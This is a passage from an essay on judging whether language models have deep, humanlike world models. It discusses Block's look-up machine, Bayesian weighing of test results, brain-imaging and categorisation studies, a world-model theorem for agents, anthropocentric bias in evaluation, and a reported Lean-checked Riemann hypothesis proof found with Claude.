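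The machine does the same job as Aunt Bertha at Marr's computational level, turning remarks into sensible replies, and differs from her at the algorithmic level, in how it finds them. But Block did not think every difference at that level counts against a system. He also imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, as if another engineer had designed them. He wrote that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument therefore excludes one sort of mechanism without requiring ours. Anyone who uses it against language models has to show that the models are more like the table than like the Martians.

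The table would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies to this objection that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good reply to a philosopher, but a tester wants to know which mechanisms could actually have produced a score. A stored list of answers is a serious possibility when the questions were in the training text, but it can't be the whole explanation of an open-ended conversation.

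Block also briefly suggests that a more realistic machine, with a fairly small store of conversations and a bag of tricks, could do as well as most people, since ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". Block's machine is close to the "bags of heuristics" that sceptics attribute to language models.

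*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to the look-up machine example, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example gives us a reason to examine behaviour more closely, not a reason to stop using it as evidence.

### Matching answers and matching programs

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the distinction its standard names in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also take the same steps with the same representations, even on different hardware. The child who adds by carrying and the child with the memorised table of sums are only weakly equivalent. Weakly equivalent systems therefore match at Marr's computational level, and strongly equivalent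 systems also match at his algorithmic level. Varma's *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (2014) likewise treats Pylyshyn's levels as parallel to Marr's.

To tell the two children apart, a psychologist could time them. Sums with a lot of carrying should slow down the first child but not the second. The psychologist could also compare which sums each finds hard, or ask them how they do it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* examines these kinds of evidence and argues that we can't use any of them to decide between rival programs unless the program's states correspond systematically to brain states. For example, a long program on fast hardware can finish at the same time as a short program on slow hardware, so we can learn about the steps from a measured time only if we know something about how long each step takes.

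Reasoning models, which write out intermediate text before they answer, seem to offer a similar measurement. If a model writes more for harder puzzles, the length of its text may correspond to the time a person spends thinking. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this kind of assumption a *linking hypothesis* because it links a measurement of a model to a measurement of people. They warn that written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, and that the answer can sometimes be found in the network's internal activity before the reasoning starts. A close match between model and human under one linking hypothesis may also weaken or disappear under another.

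### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, turned the objection into a point of logic. They studied how neuroscientists argue from neural networks to brains, and found many arguments that come down to this:

- If a model does what people do, its output will correlate with human data.
- This model's output correlates with human data.
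- So this model does what people do.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something else could have produced the correlation. Researchers could make the argument valid by reversing the first premise to "if a model's output correlates with human data, it does what people do". But Guest and Martin think nobody believes that once it is spelled out. Some networks classify ordinary photographs much as people do, yet call a panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no person can see. The reversed premise would require researchers to conclude that such a network never matched people on ordinary photographs, but they usually respond that it needs adjusting.

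The paper's example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Anyone can tell the time from either, but opening one won't reveal how the other works. The clocks match at Marr's computational level and differ at both of his lower levels. This difference matters for reliability as well as for theory. The first clock stops when its owner forgets to wind it and the second when its battery runs out, so someone who has only watched the faces can't say which will be right next month.

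This is logically correct, but scientists seldom need their evidence to prove a conclusion outright. A theory usually gains some support when a result it predicts occurs, and the question is how much. Guest and Martin say that probabilistic arguments must also run in the right direction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does start in the direction they recommend, from mechanism to result. It compares the probability of a result given the mechanism with its probability given some other mechanism.

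### How much a pass is worth

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a tester gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a model uses a humanlike mechanism for some task, and 0.8 to a rival mechanism. A system with the humanlike mechanism would pass the usual test with probability 0.9, and a system with the rival mechanism would pass with probability 0.6. The model passes. The new probability of the humanlike mechanism is

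*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27*

The tester then runs a control experiment, which the humanlike mechanism would again pass with probability 0.9 but the rival with probability only 0.1.

| Invented result | Probability if humanlike | Probability if rival | New estimate for humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | | 0.20 |
| Passes the usual test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
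| Then passes the control | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Or then fails the control | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The control is much more informative because the rival would probably fail it, while the humanlike mechanism is equally likely to pass both tests. Passing the usual test multiplies the odds in favour of the humanlike mechanism by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and passing the control multiplies them by 9. If the tests were independent, it would take six more passes on tests like the usual one to move the estimate as far as one pass on the control. Such tests are rarely independent, because a shortcut that works on one set of questions tends to work on similar ones.

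The estimate of 0.77 depends on having thought of the right rival mechanism. Suppose half of the rival's probability belongs to another mechanism, which would also pass the usual test with probability 0.6 but would pass the control with probability 0.9. Then passing the control raises the estimate only to about 0.40. The infants who chose the helpful triangle, for example, had passed several controls before anyone noticed the bounce.

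Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. If a model with the humanlike mechanism would use it so unreliably that it passed the control only half the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 0.17 instead of 0.04.

Some scientists recommend a stricter rule, that behaviour is not evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing 2024) restates this as the claim that, without such a feature, behaviour and ability are statistically independent. A system that lacks the ability would then be just as likely to behave that way as one that has it. For this to hold in the invented example, the rival mechanism would have to pass each test exactly as often as the humanlike one. That may be roughly true of a test whose answers are widely available online, but testers design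 controls to prevent it.

### Who did what to whom

Brain imaging gives some direct evidence that people and language models represent sentences differently. For *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, each shown four times. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those within a set used much the same words. One set began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In some variants the researchers added details such as a time or place. In others they swapped the roles, using the same words to describe a different event in which the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

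For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They then correlated these measurements with the sentence similarities calculated by several computer models. One model averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order. Others were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers also tested a graph of each sentence's structure, and a hybrid that sorts the words by role (who acts, what they act on, where) before comparing them. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

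Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language network, and the transformers beat the word average by only 0.001. Most of these pairs differ in vocabulary, so a model can tell them apart without representing who did what. The 918 within-set pairs control for this because their words are nearly the same.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity, same-set pairs | Correlation with people's ratings, same-set pairs |
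|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of sentence structure | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers treated swapped sentences as more alike than the brain did. Fodor and colleagues had predicted how the word average, the transformers and the hybrid would rank before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing. The result also casts doubt on earlier reports that transformers represent sentences as brains do, since most of those studies used sentences that weren't chosen to separate structure from vocabulary.

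But the transformers may still represent who did what to whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same-set pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's, better than any model in the table. The hybrid, which matched the brain best, relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. The results concern how a transformer combines role information with word meanings into one overall representation of the sentence. Fodor and colleagues say their findings do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

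Even people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity on the same-set pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest this is because the raters compared many pairs side by side, whereas the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. But the raters understood the sentences, so a poor match with the scans doesn't by itself show that a system has missed the meaning. The study is fair evidence that transformers and people differ at Marr's algorithmic level, but weak evidence that transformers have shallower models of the events the sentences describe.

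### Are language models plausible models of people?

Researchers also argue about *cognitive plausibility*, the degree to which a system works the way human minds do. Much of the recent argument is about Centaur, which Marcel Binz and his colleagues built by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices across a wide range of tasks, and its internal activity resembled human brain activity more closely after the training. Its makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

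Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that the training rewarded Centaur for matching human choices, so we should expect a good match whatever the mechanism. They call inferring humanlike computation from human-level output the "ascription fallacy". To test how much the match means, they used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Psychologists use it to see whether people merely repeat choices that were rewarded or take the structure of the task into account. Other language models, which had no training on the task and were only given information about its structure, fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training also matched brain scans closely.

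These results make Centaur's fit weaker evidence, just as a rival's success rate of 0.6 weakened the evidence from the usual test. They don't show that Centaur's mechanism is unlike ours, because the comparison systems are also language models and could share its mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore rate systems on performance, on how general they are, and on how far human psychology constrains their internal structure. They don't require a perfect copy.

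Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more hopeful. He reviews evidence that language models can learn the nested structure of sentences, in some cases from about as much text as a child might plausibly encounter. He argues that researchers can test claims about what human learners must be born with if they control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal activity. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule, that is evidence that the rule can be learned that way, even if children learn it differently. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that a match in a single model shows at most that a certain kind of system can produce the behaviour, so they would compare many models and remove components to see which components the match depends on.

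Much of this debate doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how good a model's world model is. Da Pelo and colleagues mention the aeroplane, which flies by an entirely different mechanism from a bird's and so does little to explain how birds fly. But the aeroplane still flies, and the difference in mechanism matters to a passenger only if it changes when the aeroplane will fail.

### What broad competence guarantees

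Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the performance of a sufficiently capable agent does reveal something about what is inside it. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules never change. Actions may have uncertain results, so the rules are probabilities. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent itself doesn't act randomly.

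The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as "reach the hall, then go to the bedroom", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then someone who knows only how the agent acts on each goal can work out an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

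*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, has the same 0.07 bound if it maintains that rate for goals of depth up to 901. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 has a bound of about 0.015, so the estimate could be zero.

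The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the door from the kitchen to the hall in the three-room house sticks, so going right from the kitchen works only 70% of the time. The agent starts in the bedroom and can choose between two goals. It can go left first and then get through the sticking door on at most *k* of its next ten attempts, or go right first and then get through on more than *k*. Its first action shows which bet it has taken. The better bet is "more than 6" when *k* is 6, with a probability of 0.65, and "at most 7" when *k* is 7, with a probability of 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches bets at 7, which gives the probability that the door opens, 7 out of 10. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, which is one reason the estimate has an error. Repeating this for every transition gives a complete model of the environment.

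Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents only partly observe. For partly random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimate is less accurate.

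This result gives some support to the claim that a system without a world model will fail at some goals, which evidence about people and animals couldn't establish. The theorem implies that if nobody could recover an accurate model from an agent's choices, the agent must fall short on at least one goal within the stated range. A bag of heuristics without such a model could do well on many of those goals, but not on all of them.

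The theorem is harder to apply to actual language models. Nobody has shown that one meets the bound over the whole range of goals in any realistic environment, and the real world is neither finite nor unchanging in the sense the theorem requires. Success on one-step questions doesn't guarantee a world model either, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. And a tester who already knew that a system was competent at every goal up to depth *n* would hardly need a world model to predict its performance on them.

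A model recovered in this way need not be humanlike. The method uses only the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say that it does not show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A giant table like Block's machine, listing the best action for every history and goal, would satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as a person would. The method would recover nearly the same model from both, because that model describes the environment, not how the agent represents it. Under the stricter definition, which requires an internal representation that the system uses, the table might not have a world model.

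The recovered model can also leave out which events cause which. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together, and the agent has one switch that controls both. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp sets off the fan or the fan sets off the lamp, so the agent can achieve every goal without knowing which. But if someone removed the bulb, the agent would need to know which one sets off the other to predict whether the fan would still come on.

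## The objection that human minds are the wrong yardstick

Careful testers doubt a language model's successes because a shortcut might have produced them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that testers should be just as careful with its failures. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or do badly by panicking despite knowing the material. Psychologists allow for both when they test people, but researchers who test language models mostly check for shortcuts and forget that a competent model can also perform badly.

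Millière and Rathkopf call this *anthropocentric bias*, though they suspect it comes from a reasonable wish not to see human traits where there are none. One form, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Another, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a model that succeeds by a method people don't use can't have a general ability.

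### Failures that hide an ability

Grammar tests provide their clearest example of auxiliary oversight. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, gave six models pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked each model to answer 1 or 2 to show which sentence was better English. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences when it wasn't asked the question.

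For a network that predicts the next word, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These two sentences both begin "Every child", so only the remaining words affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and then "studied" 0.002, which multiply to 0.00008. If it gives "have" 0.001 and then "studied" 0.003, the product is 0.000003. The model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times the probability of the other, so it distinguishes the two correctly. It could still go wrong at any of the other steps needed to answer the question: recognising that the question is about the sentences, comparing them, and turning the result into a 1 or a 2.

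Direct comparison generally worked as well as asking the question, or better. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's own probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a bad result from prompting does not prove that a model lacks a rule of grammar. Millière and Rathkopf call answering the question an *auxiliary task demand*, because it lowers the score but is unrelated to the ability to track grammar.

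Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. In one study, people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one that can refine its internal state many times before it answers, without producing any text in between. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds, but "glow sticks" after more. A tester who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't work out which object has to fit inside which.

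These explanations are convincing because the score recovered when the researchers removed the obstacle. Without such a check, a model's defenders could explain away any failure. When GPT models did worse on Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles with a made-up alphabet, Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting positions, which the models did badly without tools. That may be right, but people have to keep count too, and keeping track of positions is arguably part of solving the puzzle. Models also score lower on ConceptARC's grid puzzles when they are given images instead of text, and it is similarly unclear what that shows.

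A hidden ability is also little use to someone who can't access it. If customers can use a model only by asking it questions, a grasp of grammar that shows up only in its probabilities doesn't make its answers more reliable. A model that fails a task because of auxiliary factors has still failed it, even though we shouldn't infer from the failure that its understanding is shallow.

### Adding by rotation

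Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism with addition. A general method for adding counts as competence even if no person adds that way, but a memorised table of sums doesn't.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found a real case in a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed point. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a bigger clock, but its method is easier to follow on this one. Each number becomes an angle, with 30 degrees for every hour, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees stands for 2. The network did this with trigonometric identities such as

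*cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b*

The network added with cosines, which is not how children learn to add. But its method meets the homomorphism condition, because rotating by one angle and then another always ends at the angle for the sum. The network therefore had a deep model of a very small world, and it could do sums that were not in its training data.

The same network shows how one mechanism can interfere with another. Early in training, it memorised answers. It then formed a general method, but the memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them. During that period, a tester would have seen poor scores even though the network already contained the right method.

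Human minds are the obvious place to start, since they provide the only undisputed examples of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept this but want testers to treat human abilities as an initial list of what to look for, and to revise that list as they learn how the models work. If a tester defines an ability as something only a brain can have, no experiment could find it in a language model.

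### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several separately written checkers accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks and confirmed a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines.

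This is strong evidence of depth in one domain. Claude can't have retrieved the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one in 167 years. A list of examples couldn't have been enough either, because the hypothesis covers infinitely many cases. But Claude didn't work alone. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude's repeated attempts for months. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the argument appears to build on modern work in arithmetic geometry, which people developed.

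The case shows how badly a human standard can mislead, because an examiner who marked the proof on whether a person could follow it would have failed it. It doesn't show whether Claude reasons about numbers as mathematicians do. The proof's length might suggest an alien way of reasoning, but Alpöge later wrote that most of it was probably unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

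The result also doesn't show how deep Claude's models of other things are, since someone can know a lot about prime numbers and very little about plumbing. Even within mathematics, it is weaker evidence of reliability than of depth. Lean rejects any invalid step, so a system that is often wrong can keep trying until it gets one right. Nothing comparable checks a model's guess about whether a shelf will hold or why a colleague is upset.

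### Whether a world model is enough for understanding

Other critics think the standard is too easy to meet. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They use three examples from earlier writers to argue that having such a model doesn't amount to human-level understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand things in some other way.

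The philosopher Karl Popper gave the example of Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Someone could picture this and predict the jumps without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Popper thought that such a person would not have understood the theory as a solution to a problem.

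Another concerns mathematical proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, three triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) satisfy *x*² + 4*yz* = 13: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping *y* and *z* turns the first two into each other but leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. Because *y* and *z* are equal in that triple, 4*yz* is the square of 2*y*, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

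The method works for every such prime because the number of triples is always odd, so swapping can't pair them all off. Zagier proves that the number is odd with another, much stranger pairing rule. A reader can verify that rule line by line without seeing how anyone thought of it. Gupta and Pruthi say that a world model of the proof, which tracks what follows from what, likewise couldn't pick out the key idea or show why it was natural to try.

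Mathematicians are now in that position with the Riemann proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three results announced on the same day. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

Their remaining example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone puts 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. A row called the divisor stretch falls if the computer finds a divisor, and another called the prime stretch falls if it finds none. Suppose we ask why no domino in the divisor stretch fell. A model that tracks every domino supports only the answer that none of the neighbouring dominoes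 fell either. The better answer is that 641 is prime, and Gupta and Pruthi say that tracking dominoes would never reveal it.

This example doesn't work against world models in general, because a world model can leave out individual dominoes. Let *h* map the starting arrangement to the number of dominoes in the input row, and the final arrangement to the name of the stretch that fell. If the whole run counts as one step, the model's rule *t* is "prime stretch if the number is prime, otherwise divisor stretch". For every number above one, running the dominoes and then applying *h* gives the same result as applying *h* and then *t*, so the homomorphism condition holds, and primality is part of the model. This model also makes it obvious that no even number above two will trigger the prime stretch, whereas the detailed model would have to simulate the numbers one by one.

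Gupta and Pruthi expected this reply. They say that if a world model's states can include any abstraction, the idea can accommodate every case and explains nothing. That is a fair complaint about world models as a general theory of understanding, but a claim that a particular network represents primality can still be false. Researchers could test it by using a probe to look for "prime" and "not prime", then intervening to check whether the network's prediction depends on them.

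Bohr's theory and Zagier's proof are better examples, because someone could know what happens next in the atom or the proof without knowing why the theory was needed or why a step was worth trying. They give us good reason not to treat "has a world model" as the same as "understands". Someone testing only how deep and reliable a world model is can accept that distinction.

### Do people meet the standard?

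The case for borrowing from the study of minds assumes that people have world models. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz denies this in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*. He argues that the brain's job is to produce useful behaviour, not to store information for its own sake. If the senses receive enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to guide action directly and skip the reconstruction. On this view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move to get through it. Barenholtz thinks language models similarly store no model of the world, and produce each word by feeding the previous ones back in.

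The argument is most convincing when the door is in view. It is less convincing for Gallistel's ant, which heads straight for a nest it can't see, or for an engineer thinking about a bridge that doesn't exist yet. Barenholtz might say that the ant is only feeding its past movements back in as input. But the ant would still have a running record of its position, so part of the disagreement is about what to call a model. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026), which builds on Barenholtz's theory, concedes that the theory gives too little weight to what the individual brain contributes, including the judgement that makes a remark right rather than merely fitting.

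Even if people do have world models, those models can be shallower than they think. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They had overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as capital cities, on the plots of films, or on procedures such as cooking pasta.

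Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. People may have this illusion because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works.

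A drop in self-ratings mainly measures overconfidence, and some people may understand a zip better than they can explain. Still, the studies make it hard to say what "the human standard" is. For everyday devices, the models people actually have may be easy to match, while many people would fall short of the models they believe they have. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call it anthropocentric bias to hold AI systems to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

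### Foreseeing how a system will apply a concept

The best defence of a human standard is that people who work with a system have to foresee how it will apply the concepts in their instructions. This defence works even if human minds are neither deep nor accurate. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to delete duplicate files. A human assistant would know to keep both the signed and the unsigned copy of a contract. An agent that treats any two files with the same wording as duplicates might delete the signed one. Its concept of a duplicate is clear and would be fine for a folder of downloaded articles, but it differs from the manager's.

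People who can explain a concept can usually use it, so we rarely check how a colleague will apply every word. Language models can sometimes explain a concept without being able to use it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Mancoridis and others (2025) on "Potemkin understanding", in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then misapplied it in ways that no person who could give the definition would. Newer models may do this less often, but the finding shows why a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person.

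This defence covers concepts that people use to give a system instructions, set limits on it or interpret its reports. It is strongest for words like "duplicate", "urgent" or "rude", where the right answer depends largely on how people use the word. A system should apply these words to roughly the same cases as its users do, and they should be able to anticipate its mistakes.

People sometimes need explanations they can build on. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a proof that a machine can check from one that gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. A proof checked in Lean is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to extend the proof needs a version they can follow. Claude doesn't have to find that version the way a human would.

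The defence doesn't justify requiring a humanlike mechanism, since a system could use a quite different method and still draw the line between duplicates and originals where we do. It also doesn't justify marking a system down for avoiding common human mistakes, or using people as the standard of depth where we can use the world itself, as we do for weather forecasts.

People can also learn to work with concepts that aren't their own. A shepherd can predict what a dog will do without supposing that the dog thinks about sheep as a person does. But that takes time and practice, and a language model may be replaced before its users get used to it. Humanlike concepts spare them most of this effort. But an agent could apply its own idea of a duplicate consistently to ten thousand files and still horrify the manager, so whether its concepts match ours and how consistently it applies them need separate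 tests.

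## Whether a model's concepts are organised so that it can use them

An office manager who tells an AI agent to delete duplicate files needs to know what the agent counts as a duplicate. Psychologists have long studied what people count as a bird, a fruit or a piece of furniture. They use the term *conceptual structure* for how a person's concepts relate to one another and to the things they apply to.

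Concepts are organised partly by category and similarity. People class both robins and penguins as birds, but find a robin more like a sparrow than a penguin. They also think some members of a category are better examples than others, which psychologists call *typicality*. In studies from the 1970s, people rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, and a dress as more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

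Concepts also have causal roles. Someone who hears that a robin has broken its wing expects it to stop flying but not to stop singing. Causal roles bear most directly on depth, because a deep world model has to support what-if questions, such as what a robin could still do with a broken wing. Many comparisons between people and language models start with similarity, which is easier to measure because psychologists can ask people to rate it.

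### Comparing similarities

A network represents the word "red" as a long list of numbers, which researchers can't compare directly with a person's idea of red. *Representational similarity analysis* instead compares the relations between items. For example, researchers might ask people to rate how different red looks from orange, red from blue, and orange from blue. They then record the network's activity for each colour word, calculate the distance between the recordings for each pair, and correlate those distances with people's ratings.

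For example, an invented network A might represent each word by two numbers, with red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). The distance from orange to blue is 5, by Pythagoras. Network B has red at (0, 0), orange at (4, 0) and blue at (0, 3).

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 6 | 4 | 3 |
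| Orange and blue | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.94 | 0.19 |

To get the correlation for network A, we subtract the average from each list, which leaves −3, 1 and 2 for people and −1, 0 and 1 for the network. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding gives 5. Dividing by √14 × √2, which adjusts for how spread out the two lists are, gives 0.94. Network B also places orange and blue furthest apart, as people do, but it places red closer to blue than to orange, and its correlation is only 0.19. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but a hundred colour words would give 4,950 pairs.

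Abdou and colleagues used this method in their 2021 study of colour words. They found a correlation of about 0.2, close to network B's. It was statistically significant, so models trained only on text had picked up something about how colours look. In a 2022 study that Yildirim and Paul also describe, Patel and Pavlick gave larger models, including GPT-3, a few examples from a single hue such as red. The models then did better than chance on the rest of the colour space.

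### Categories and their best examples

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the data from three classic 1970s studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared it with the internal representations of more than 40 language models.

They first tested whether the models' representations fall into the same categories as people's. They used a standard algorithm called *k*-means to sort each model's representations into as many groups as people had categories, then scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' initial representations, which don't yet take context into account, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

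A match like this doesn't take a sophisticated model. BERT-large, an older network about 200 times smaller than the largest one tested, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, older still, scored about as well as modern language models at their best. Yet they give each word a single fixed representation based on the words that occur near it. If nearby words are enough to separate robins from chairs, doing so is little evidence of deep understanding. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes such cases.

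Typicality was harder for the models. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. BERT's correlation was 0.38, but most next-token models stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them.

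I would put it more narrowly: in these models, typical birds are not reliably close to "bird".

A network could represent typicality in some other way, which a probe or a direct question might reveal. The method also requires access to a model's internal representations, so Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They also asked how efficiently people and models group things, using a score that adds two costs:

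*L = I(X;C) + βD*

*I(X;C)* measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. For eight items, it is 1 bit with two groups of four and 2 bits with four pairs. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that distance counts. Smaller groups raise *I(X;C)* and lower *D*.

The models' groupings always had a lower total score than people's categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept less compact categories because they need them for flexible reasoning. The result only weakly supports that idea, because *k*-means searches for groups with a small *D*, and people did not form categories such as furniture that way. The score also had no clear relation to how well the models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

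### Left, right and minimal pairs

Representational similarity analysis ignores direction. Suppose one network represents the kitchen, hall and bedroom of the three-room house at exactly the right distances from one another, while a second has learned the mirror image of the house, with the kitchen on the right. The distances are the same in both networks, so the analysis would give both a perfect score. But the second network would be wrong about where every step to the left or right leads.

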